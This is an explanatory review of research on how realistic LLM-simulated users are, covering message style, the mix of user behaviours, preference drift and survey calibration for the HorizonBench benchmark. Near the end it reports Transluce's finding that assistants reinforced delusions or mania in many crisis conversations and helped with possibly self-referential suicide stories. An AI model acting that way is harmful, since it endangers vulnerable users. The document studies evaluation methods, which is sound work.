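The comparison framework, RealSim, has eight dimensions: length, intent, feedback, emotion, language, personal information, knowledge and errors. For dimensions with categories, Liu and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of frequencies. If 10% of real messages and 50% of simulated ones praise the assistant, and the rest give no feedback, the distance is 40 on a scale from 0 to 100.

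| User | User turns | Words per conversation | Distance from real users: feedback | Distance from real users: personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 7.0 | 150 | – | – |
| UserLM | 7.4 | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 4.3 | 309 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, informed | 5.2 | 412 | 25.4 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, generic | 7.0 | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, informed | 6.3 | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
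| GPT-5.2, generic | 5.0 | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, informed | 7.0 | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

A real user writes about 21 words per message, while GPT-5.2 with an informed persona writes 300. Messages from the prompted simulators also contain praise for the assistant much more often and tend to include more about the user's relationships, past and plans. Real job applicants mostly want the chatbot to write or edit something, while GPT-4o mini's messages tend to be questions about how to improve a resume.

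The informed personas made every model less like real users in how it disclosed personal information. This is a concern for simulations that start from a latent state, which give the simulator far more to disclose than a one-line persona does. Their prompts can tell the simulated user to hold back information, as HorizonBench's do, but Liu and colleagues did not test such instructions.

UserLM came closest to real users on most measures, but it had two advantages. It was trained on WildChat, which supplied some of the real dialogues, and the settings rejected any message longer than 25 words, so it could not be wordy. The turn counts also partly reflect the design, since every simulator had to continue until turn four and stop by turn ten.

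Another model assigned most of the labels. Its F1 for positive feedback was 0.78 on 90 conversations that the researchers labeled by hand. Small differences between simulators may therefore come from labeling errors, though the largest differences are unlikely to.

### Comparing the mix of behaviors

A simulator could match real users on average length and politeness but still leave out whole types of user. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* by comparing how often each kind of behavior occurs among real and simulated users. They extracted the user's goal from each of 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations in WildChat and gave the goals to 24 simulators.

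Their method has three steps. First, a model describes how the user behaves in each conversation without mentioning the topic, for example whether the user gives background information or just issues commands. Second, an embedding model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. Third, the k-means clustering algorithm sorts the real and simulated conversations together into 500 groups. It assigns each conversation to the nearest group center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats. The researchers can then compare the shares of real and simulated conversations in each group.

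An invented example with three groups shows how the comparison works:

| Group | Real (P) | Simulated (Q) | Average (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short commands | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Full, polite requests | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Pasted text with no instruction | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far P and Q are from their average:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

The first sum is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2), which is about 0.102. The second is about 0.126, so the divergence, which is the average of the two, is about 0.114. It would be 0 if the shares were identical and 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) if the real and simulated users had no group in common.

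To find out how much real users differ from one another, Mehri and colleagues matched each conversation with one in which another real user had a similar goal. They then compared the two sets in the same way.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
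| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.334 | 0.533 |
| UserLM | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Two random samples of 5,000 from the same population would score roughly 0.025 with 500 groups, so the two sets of real users are practically indistinguishable. The best simulators are nowhere near that. If there were only two styles of user, a score of 0.246 would mean that about five in six real users had one style and five in six simulated users had the other. (These comparisons assume natural logarithms, which the paper does not specify.)

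UserLM scored best on writing, but its score may be too favorable because it was trained on WildChat. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the models not specially trained as simulators. Larger models were not always more realistic, as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama came closer to real users than the 70-billion one. Mixing conversations from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 gave a score of 0.226 on coding, which was better than either model alone but still eight times the figure for real users.

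On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who reject a solution or ask for an alternative. It mostly left out terse, businesslike users who give orders, and added greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks that real users rarely write.

Some of the gap may come from the assistants. The real users talked to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5, a 2026 model. Real people might also behave differently with a newer assistant. The comparison between two sets of real users doesn't measure this effect, because both sets talked to ChatGPT.

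### Customer service with 451 people

The third study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), had people and simulators talk to the same AI agent, GPT-5.2. It used τ-bench, a test in which the agent handles requests from airline and retail customers. A language model normally plays the customer, but the researchers had 451 people play the role, with three sessions for each of 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators.

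The agent succeeded in 63.6% of sessions with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one, so testing with simulators could overstate how well an agent serves human customers.

One task was to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human customer wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later could not say which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the question in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15% of their messages, and GPT-4o in 49%.

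A session counts as a success here only if the agent left the database in exactly the expected state, but people considered the task a success in 71% of the sessions that failed this check. Participants who forgot or mistyped a detail while playing a role may also account for some of the lower success rate with people. Real customers make such mistakes too, though perhaps less often when the booking is their own.

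#### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine six scores into the User-Sim Index:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 cover style, the amount of information given, clarification, and reactions to errors. ECE is the difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers, averaged over five levels of task difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

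Each of the first four scores averages several measurements, and each measurement compares the simulator's value M with the human value H:

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For politeness, GPT-4o gets 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 48. For short messages it gets only 7.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Success rates | Ratings | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
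| People, compared with each other | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7 | 77.4 | 56.5 | 43.9 | 87.1 | 71.7 | 62.4 |
| UserLM | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| HumanLM | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 80.8 | 61.6 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest score of the 31. The index mostly compares averages, so a simulator whose customers are all alike could still score well. The method with 500 groups would penalize such a simulator.

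Simulator rankings also differ greatly between studies. HumanLM, a simulator trained on real people's responses, nearly tied for first on coding but came last in customer service, where Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from first to 27th of 31. Agents succeeded less often with the simulators trained to resemble people than with real people. Zhou and colleagues think these simulators did badly because they could not follow the detailed role instructions. A simulator that is realistic for one kind of conversation may therefore be a poor choice for another, such as emotional support, which makes up about a quarter of HorizonBench's conversations.

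Asking for realism in the prompt did not solve the problem in a small test with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks. The new prompt told the simulator to reveal information gradually and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Simulated copies of particular people

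Whereas these studies match only tasks, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated particular people in *PRISM-X*. They invited back 530 people who had taken part in PRISM two years earlier and had each one chat with four assistants and rank them. GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment, using that person's demographics, values and description of how an AI should behave.

A model rated the users' messages from 1 to 10:

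| Trait of the user's messages | People | Simulated copies |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |
| Flattery and agreement | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Unprompted self-disclosure | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating details from the profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |

The simulated copies of participants ranked the four assistants in the same overall order as people did, but they were much worse at predicting individual preferences. A copy picked its participant's favorite assistant 32% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. For comparison, participants' own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favorite 69% of the time.

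A simulated population may be good enough to find out which assistant people like best on average. But HorizonBench's questions are about what one person wants, and a simulated user's profile, messages and choices may not be related to each other the way any real person's are.

The assistant also responded differently to the copies than to real users. When a real user became more flattering, the assistant's next reply tended to be more flattering too, but when a simulated user did so, the reply became slightly less flattering. Kirk and colleagues used an older model and a simple prompt to simulate users, so newer simulators may do better.

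### What happens to assistants trained with simulators

An unrealistic simulator matters more if developers use it to train an assistant, since the assistant learns to suit the simulator instead of real users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, changing only the simulator. The simplest simulator was a model prompted to play a user. Another was that same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat.

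The researchers then had 283 people work on a writing task with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. They also had language models judge replies to WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult real requests.

| Comparison | Win rate with people | Win rate on WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing simulator, against no such training | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against no such training | 58.1% | 68.4% |
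| Fine-tuned against role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 63.9% |

Training with the role-playing simulator made no detectable difference to people. The WildBench results may favor the fine-tuned simulator because it and WildBench both draw on WildChat. This concern applies less to the study with people, who chose their own topics from a list.

Making the role-playing simulator more realistic raised the trained assistant's WildBench win rate over the untrained one, from 55.4% to 59.9% with real opening messages and to 61.3% in a version with varied personas. A larger model for the role-playing simulator brought no significant improvement, but a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the win rate to 75.0%.

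The role-playing simulator also failed to reveal the difference that people noticed between the two trained assistants. When it played the user, model judges scored the assistants almost equally, at 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the scores were 72.9 and 82.5.

#### Synthetic data for training the simulator

User simulators need training data, and synthetic data is cheaper than real data. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe a month spent trying to make synthetic data work for HumanLM. They trained one model on 10,000 synthetic responses and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same algorithm and rewarding each model for responses similar to those in its data. The reward rose steadily on the synthetic data but barely moved on the real data.

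To explain this, they measured how predictable each kind of text was to Qwen3-8B, a model that had seen neither dataset. GPT-4o mini's responses were about as predictable to Qwen3-8B as its own. Real responses were less predictable and much more varied. When asked to comment on a Reddit post about politics and social media, models agreed or disagreed for similar reasons each time, while many real people mocked its author.

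The experiment shows that synthetic users are easier to imitate than real ones. Wu and Khatua do not report testing both models on the same real responses, so the experiment does not directly show that a simulator trained on synthetic data would be worse at imitating people. Their data also consists of comments to other people, not requests to an assistant. Still, a developer who saw only the synthetic results could easily think the method was working.

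### What the gap means for a six-month history

HorizonBench conversations average about 27 turns. If each message counts as a turn, the user writes about 14 messages, twice as many as in the real dialogues that Liu and colleagues selected for being long. Suh and colleagues report that 91% of all WildChat conversations have five or fewer user messages.

HorizonBench's simulated users probably write more per conversation than real users, though the individual messages are not especially long. A history of 163,000 tokens over 159 conversations averages roughly 770 words per conversation, or about 28 per message. If the user writes half of those words, that is about 385 per conversation, compared with 150 for real users. The simulated users also talk to the assistant nearly every day, while 32% of the participants whom Kirk and colleagues surveyed in 2025 used a language model daily.

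Nobody has tested how these differences affect HorizonBench's scores, but the likely direction of each is fairly clear:

| Simulated users | Likely effect on the questions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose more about their lives | Easier | A real user might never mention the event that changed a preference |
| Write in full, explicit sentences | Easier | Fragments leave more for the assistant to guess |
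| Resemble one another | Easier | Knowing what people like the user usually want is more helpful |
| Object less often | Harder | A complaint about an unwanted story would show that the preference had changed |
| Write more in total | Slightly harder | There is more text to search |

Disclosure is probably the most important difference. HorizonBench guarantees that the simulated user mentions the life event, so Mei Ling Chen tells the assistant about her campaign. A real candidate who used the assistant mainly for menus and staff schedules might not mention it, and then no model could infer that she now wanted action plans. Disclosure also matters within HorizonBench, where GPT-6 Astra did much better once the user had stated the new preference.

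The lack of objections could matter nearly as much. In the months after her preference changes, a real user would presumably receive several replies in the old style and might complain about one of them. A simulated user who thanks the assistant for another story gives no such evidence, and may even suggest that her preference hasn't changed. The extra text matters less, since cutting the history to the relevant conversations did not help either of the models Li and colleagues tested.

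The effects work in opposite directions, so it is unclear whether the best score on HorizonBench, 52.8%, overestimates or underestimates how well a model would do with real users. Models might also rank differently with real users, for example if some rely more than others on users who state things explicitly.

### Evidence that covers weeks or months

RealSim, the comparison with WildChat and the τ-bench study all examine single conversations. A simulator could pass all three tests and still produce users who change their minds too often, too neatly or for the wrong reasons. No published study seems to have compared months of simulated conversations with an assistant against months of real ones, though a few come close.

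*REALTALK* (2025) collected 21 days of messages between pairs of real people and compared them with simulated dialogues of similar length. The simulated speakers showed excessive empathy, even on negative topics, while the real people had a wider range of emotions and became closer over time. Two people have reasons to grow closer that a user and an assistant may not have.

The longest comparison uses three months of activity by 200 people on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, measured how much a person's interests changed from one day to the next:

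drift = 1 − (categories present on both days / categories present on either day)

Drift is the share of categories that appear on only one of two days. Someone who watches cooking, sports and news on Monday and cooking and music on Tuesday has one category in common out of four, so the drift is 0.75. Real users averaged 0.63, and the simulated speakers in LoCoMo averaged 0.17. If assistant users vary as much as these real users, a model has to separate lasting changes from much daily variation, which simulated histories may leave out.

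The comparison is loose because a platform that recommends dozens of videos a day will produce more variety than a chat between two friends, real or simulated. Watching a cooking video is also a weaker sign of preference than asking for action plans.

Chen and colleagues also had language models predict what the Kuaishou users would do next, given their histories. The models predicted far too many likes, purchases and other positive actions, and made the users too similar to one another. The variation within one person's history was about 29% of the variation between people for real users, but 70% to 87% for simulated ones, so simulated users differed from each other only a little more than a single simulated user differed over time.

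The same data gives some idea of where real changes come from. The researchers had a model trace the events that led to each of 180 purchases and similar actions, and people checked the results. More than 60% of the actions depended on an event more than three days earlier, and 82% involved more than one part of the platform, such as a search followed by a live stream. An assistant would see only the parts that its user mentioned.

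Simulated users may also change their preferences more often than real users do. Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions they had written in 2023 of how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Just under half edited their descriptions when given the chance, and most of the edits were small. HorizonBench's simulated users seem to change some of their preferences nearly every week.

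The two figures measure different things. A person could still want honest, concise answers in general but change their mind about stories and action plans, and people who see their own earlier statement may be inclined to agree with it. But if specific preferences are anywhere near as stable as general ones, an assistant that kept using an old preference would be wrong much less often with real users than with HorizonBench's simulated ones, while an assistant that assumed every major event had changed what its user wanted would be wrong more often.

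## Fitting simulators to longitudinal surveys and private chat logs

An evaluator can guess how often simulated users should change their preferences or set the rate by *calibration*, which means choosing a simulator's parameters from measurements of real people. Li and colleagues calibrate HorizonBench with a 13-week survey of preferences and a study of chats with AI companions. Other evaluators have used private chat logs.

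### The 13-week study

In the survey, 160 people answered seven questionnaires, spaced about two weeks apart. Each time, they rated 52 preferences on a seven-point scale, from strong dislike (or "not at all important") to strong liking (or "very important"). The preferences fall into 13 categories, with four in each. Six categories are concrete, such as food, media and daily rhythms, and seven concern values, such as risk, planning and achievement.

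Participants also described one new event that they expected in the next two weeks, selected six preferences relevant to it and rated them. In the next questionnaire, they rated those preferences again and reported whether the event was finished, underway, delayed or cancelled. Events from the last questionnaire had no follow-up, so each person contributed six events, for a total of 960.

The main estimate uses the 470 events that were finished or underway and had all six pairs of ratings. For each event, Li and colleagues count the ratings that moved by at least c points in either direction, and call this number K(c). An event counts as changing the person's preferences if K(c) is between two and five, the range that the generator uses:

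p(c) = (events with 2 ≤ K(c) ≤ 5) / 470

Suppose someone starts evening classes, and their six ratings move by 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 points. With a threshold of three points, two ratings have changed and the event counts, but with a threshold of four, only one has changed and the event doesn't count.

| Threshold | Events that count | Share of the 470 | Average number of ratings changed in those events |
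|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | about 327 | 69.6% | 3.92 |
| 2 points | about 215 | 45.7% | 3.00 |
| 3 points | about 82 | 17.5% | 2.61 |
| 4 points | about 31 | 6.6% | 2.58 |

Li and colleagues use three points to capture large changes. This gives a rate of 17.5%, close to the generator's 0.15. If the events were independent, sampling error would put the true rate between about 14% and 21%. The range is probably wider because each person contributed several events.

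The choice of threshold affects the setting far more than sampling error does. A threshold of two points would have supported a setting three times as high, and one of four points a setting less than half as high. We can't tell from the scale which threshold is right, because a three-point drop can take someone from liking crowds to disliking them, or only from liking them strongly to not minding them. The generator, by contrast, replaces one value with a clearly different one, such as changing "stories" to "action plans".

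The April version of the paper already used 0.15, and its description of how preferences change does not mention a survey. The survey therefore looks more like a check on an existing setting than the source of it, and the check is not very demanding because there were four thresholds to choose from.

### From the survey to the simulator

The 17.5% is the share of events that accompanied a change in preferences. Estimating how many changes the events caused would require subtracting the rate at which preferences change anyway. For example, if equally large changes accompanied 12% of cancelled events, the events themselves might explain only 5.5 of the 17.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues exclude delayed and cancelled events from their main estimate and don't report this comparison.

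Cancelled events would be an imperfect comparison, since a cancelled wedding may change someone more than a wedding does. The 52 recurring preferences are another possible comparison, because participants rated them every two weeks whatever happened. But participants chose the six linked preferences for their relevance, so those might have been more likely to change anyway.

#### Noise in the ratings

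People also give different ratings on different days without having changed their minds. Suppose no event had any effect, and each rating moved by three or more points purely by chance with probability q. The share of events with two to five such ratings would be

1 − (1 − q)⁶ − 6q(1 − q)⁵ − q⁶

which equals 17.5% when q is about 0.13. In other words, the whole estimate could come from noise if roughly one rating in eight moved that far by chance. That would take a typical random error of a little over one point per rating, which doesn't seem far-fetched for single questions about how much someone likes spicy food or crowds.

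There is weak evidence that the changes in ratings are not pure noise. The events that counted had an average of 2.61 changed ratings, compared with the 2.2 expected if ratings moved independently. Changes therefore tend to occur together, as they would if events caused them, but they would also occur together if some participants answered more carelessly than others. Asking the same questions again after a day or two would measure the noise directly.

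#### Two weeks and six months

If someone has one planned event every two weeks, and 17.5% of these events change several preferences, they would go through about 2.3 such changes over the 13 two-week periods in six months. A HorizonBench user goes through about 24 if the 0.15 probability applies at every conversation. Matching the survey would require a probability of about 0.014 per conversation.

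Real people also have events they didn't plan or didn't choose to describe, so 2.3 may be too low, while noise makes it too high. These errors can't easily explain a tenfold difference. The survey gives a rate per event, and the generator seems to apply nearly the same number per conversation.

The estimate also doesn't show whether a change lasts. A HorizonBench user keeps the new value until another event replaces it. If many real changes faded within a month, Mei Ling Chen might want stories again by the time of her debate, and the "outdated" reply would be correct. The survey data could be used to check this, because participants kept rating the preferences linked to earlier events, but the calibration uses only the first two weeks.

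#### Planned events, fires and diagnoses

Participants had to know about their events in advance, which excluded surprises such as a restaurant fire or a diagnosis. Unexpected events may well change people more. People may also have begun adjusting to a planned event before they gave their first rating, which would hide part of its effect. Each follow-up asked about other significant events, so the 52 recurring preferences could be used to roughly estimate the effect of unplanned ones.

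A more basic problem is that the survey gives the rate of change but not its direction, so the generator still has no data on how a fire or a campaign changes what people want. Collecting that data would require asking many people who had gone through similar events how an assistant should reply, whereas the survey's categories mostly concern life in general.

#### Who took part

Li and colleagues standardized the spelling of job titles and found that 139 of the 160 participants (86.9%) reported work in data annotation or AI training. All but one participant was under 40, 80% of participants were single and 87.5% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. People who rate things for a living may answer more consistently than others, or more quickly and less carefully. They may also guess that a study asking them to forecast their preferences is designed to detect changes in those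 preferences. Most participants were not people like a restaurant owner with a community to rebuild.

Outsiders can check much of this because Li and colleagues released 83,024 ratings and forecasts, the event descriptions and the code for the estimate. Anyone could use these to calculate the rate for cancelled events or follow a preference for longer than two weeks. To protect privacy, the team released age, occupation and other characteristics only as totals, so outsiders can't test whether the annotators changed more or less than the other 21 participants.

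### Variation within one person

Li and colleagues cite *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) for the more general idea that users should have changing states. It reports that 72–74% of the variation in people's expressed psychology is within one person, and the rest is between people. In April, Li and colleagues cited it as showing that "most variance in user behavior" comes from states. In November, they wrote more cautiously that variation in states can dominate in some settings.

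The data are 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people, three each, from three different communities. Two programs extracted features from each post, one by matching words against dictionaries and the other with a language model. GPT-4o then filled in psychological questionnaires as if it were the author, which produced scores on 26 scales, such as neuroticism and appetite for financial risk. Harry and colleagues divided the variation using the intraclass correlation:

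ICC = Var(trait) / (Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error))

Trait is what stays the same about a person, and state is what changes from one occasion to the next. The 72–74% is everything other than trait, so it includes measurement error as well as state, as *Personas Are Not People* (2026) also points out.

The error seems to be large. The two methods' scores for the same scale had an average correlation of only 0.06, so a post that one method rated as unusually neurotic was hardly more likely than other posts to be rated that way by the other method. Harry and colleagues put more weight on the correlation between each post's 26 scores from one method and its 26 scores from the other, which averaged 0.71. But some scales run from 1 to 5 and others up to 7, and nearly everyone scores low on gambling and high on kindness. If the comparison used unstandardized scores, as the formula suggests,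 the scores of two posts by different people would probably also be strongly correlated.

Having only three posts per person creates a further problem. Suppose the scores were pure noise with variance V, so that people did not differ at all. Averages of three posts would still vary between people, with variance V/3. If the calculation treats that as a real difference, the share between people is

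(V/3) / (V/3 + V) = 25%

The study's 26–28% is barely above this. Harry and colleagues do not fully specify their calculation, but they acknowledge that sampling error inflates the figure for differences between people. Subtracting that error would leave about 4%. This is implausibly low compared with the 20–40% they cite from earlier personality research, and suggests that the scores contain little stable information about anyone.

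Harry and colleagues argue that noise would not produce the sensible differences they found between communities, such as higher neuroticism scores for posts in forums about depression and suicide. These differences show that the scores respond to what a post is about, but not that topic explains most of the variation within a person. When the researchers subtracted each community's average, the share of variation within people rose slightly, from 72.7% to 73.4%.

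People surely behave differently from one situation to another, and decades of psychology research support this better than the Reddit scores do. This claim differs from HorizonBench's, because someone who writes anxiously in one forum and confidently in another hasn't changed their preferences. A simulator based on this research would vary a user's mood and manner from day to day and need far fewer permanent changes.

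A second experiment by Harry and colleagues is more relevant to simulators. They gave GPT-4o and two smaller models six psychological profiles and 127 questions about values and dilemmas. Each model gave similar answers whichever profile it received. The published prompt tells the model to answer *as* the person described, so the result suggests that detailed profiles did little to make simulated people differ, at least with these older models. The paper instead presents the result as a failure to adapt to users.

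### Topics from companion chats

HorizonBench's mix of topics comes from Character.AI chats donated as part of a larger study by Zhang and colleagues. They surveyed 1,131 US adults who had used the platform for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. Participants who donated chats chose which to share and received an extra $20. A language model summarized each session, and a topic-modeling program that also uses a language model identified the recurring themes.

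In the study, 11.8% of participants chose companionship when they had to name their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.1% used terms such as "friend" or "partner" when they described the relationship in their own words. Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one companionship conversation. How often a simulated user looks for company could therefore depend heavily on which kind of data is used to calibrate the simulator.

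HorizonBench takes its topics from the users who donated sessions but does not match the length of their conversations. The donated sessions averaged about 95 messages, compared with 27 turns in a HorizonBench conversation.

### Private logs

Companies that run chatbots have far more conversations than anyone could collect through donations, but they can't publish them freely. Two projects from 2026 show how evaluators can use these logs without releasing them.

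#### MemReal-Bench

*We Are What We Remember* (Jia, Wu et al., 2026) introduced MemReal-Bench, a benchmark that tests how well AI characters use their shared history with a user. The team, mostly from the company Kuaikan World, started with a month of real conversations between users and characters. Their pipeline first reduced these to descriptions of the users, their habits and how their relationships developed. A generator then wrote new conversations from the descriptions, without access to the original chats. The pipeline extracted facts from the new conversations and turned them into test questions.

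The benchmark has 4,617 turns of dialogue, with 511 direct questions that test whether a model recalls a fact and 310 cases that test whether it uses the history in an ordinary reply, for example by keeping the distance a user once asked for. When a model received exactly the right memories, it answered 96.7% of the direct questions correctly but used the memory properly in only 50.7% of the ordinary replies, and in 20% of those that depended on a user's preferences. HorizonBench and PrefEval found the same gap between having a preference in the prompt and acting on it.

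The real chats shape the people and relationships in MemReal-Bench, but the answers come from the synthetic conversations, after the generator has written them. The recorded facts should therefore appear in the text, but they can't establish with certainty what any real user wanted.

Jia and colleagues released the dataset, so outsiders can check the answers against the conversations, but not whether the invented users resemble the real ones, which would require the original logs. The team's own memory system, MindMem, also learned from the company's private chats, though from different users. It beat the best competing system by 24 points on the ordinary replies, but scored below two competitors on LoCoMo, which has no connection to the company. Exposure to the company's chats may explain part of its lead on the ordinary replies.

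#### Transluce's simulated users in crisis

Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a test in August 2026 of how assistants respond to people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Transluce ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of AI models. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 kinds of behavior it had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Recent models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the relevant conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

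To make the simulated users more realistic, Transluce used anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. It released a dataset describing this use of the assistants, along with the simulated conversations, the user profiles, the scoring rules and the judges' verdicts. It also published a template of its agreements with the companies and disclosed the conditions under which it worked.

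Outsiders can therefore rescore the conversations, run the same users against a new model, or compare the simulated users with the published description of real ones. But they have to trust that the description summarizes the logs fairly, and two of the companies being evaluated supplied the information behind it. The description also covers only ChatGPT and Claude, while the test includes models from at least six other developers. Transluce designed many of the users as difficult edge cases, so the percentages don't estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

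Most of these scores depend little on the user's hidden state, because a clinician can tell from the transcript whether a reply encourages a delusion. Creative writing is harder to judge. Recent models still help with stories about suicide when details suggest the story may be about the user. Transluce can decide in advance whether a simulated user is at risk, but it could not determine from any collection of logs which real people asking for such stories are at risk.

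### What calibration can and cannot fix

Logs show how often users bring up a topic, how long their messages are and how often they complain. A developer can adjust a simulator until it matches these figures. Models trained on real messages already write more like real users. Developers can also use repeated surveys to fit the rate at which simulated users' preferences change, provided that the surveys measure the noise in the answers and use the same unit of time as the simulator.

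Matching what users write does not pin down what they want. The share of users who send a given message depends on both factors from Bayes' rule:

P(message) = Σ P(message | state) × P(state)

The sum runs over all the states a user could be in, and logs show only the total. The following example uses invented numbers and compares two simulators of users in Chen's position, each of whom has just received a story.

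| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who want plans | 40% | 20% |
| Complaints among users who want plans | 40% | 70% |
| Complaints among users who want stories | 10% | 10% |
| Complaints overall | 22% | 22% |
| Chance that a user who complains wants plans | 73% | 64% |
| Chance that a user who doesn't complain wants plans | 31% | 8% |

If 22% of real users complain, both simulators match the logs perfectly, and a million more conversations of the same kind would not show which one is right. But the simulators differ on the majority of users, who say nothing. An assistant trained with simulator B would learn to treat silence as approval, which would be a mistake if simulator A were right.

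If 40% of surveyed people in this position said they wanted plans, simulator A would be the better choice. But there would still be a 27% chance that a particular user who complained wanted stories and just disliked this one. Calibration can make such probabilities more accurate, but it can't establish what that user wanted.

It would also help to measure states and messages in the same people. HorizonBench takes its rate of change from one group and its topics from another, and a language model supplies the connection between what a user wants and what they write. Harry and colleagues recommend questioning consenting users at the moment they write, a method psychologists call ecological momentary assessment. Combining the answers with several months of the same users' chat logs would show how often people in a given state complain, hint or say nothing. The questions might make participants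 more aware of their preferences and more likely to mention them, so the study would also need a group that donated chats without being questioned.
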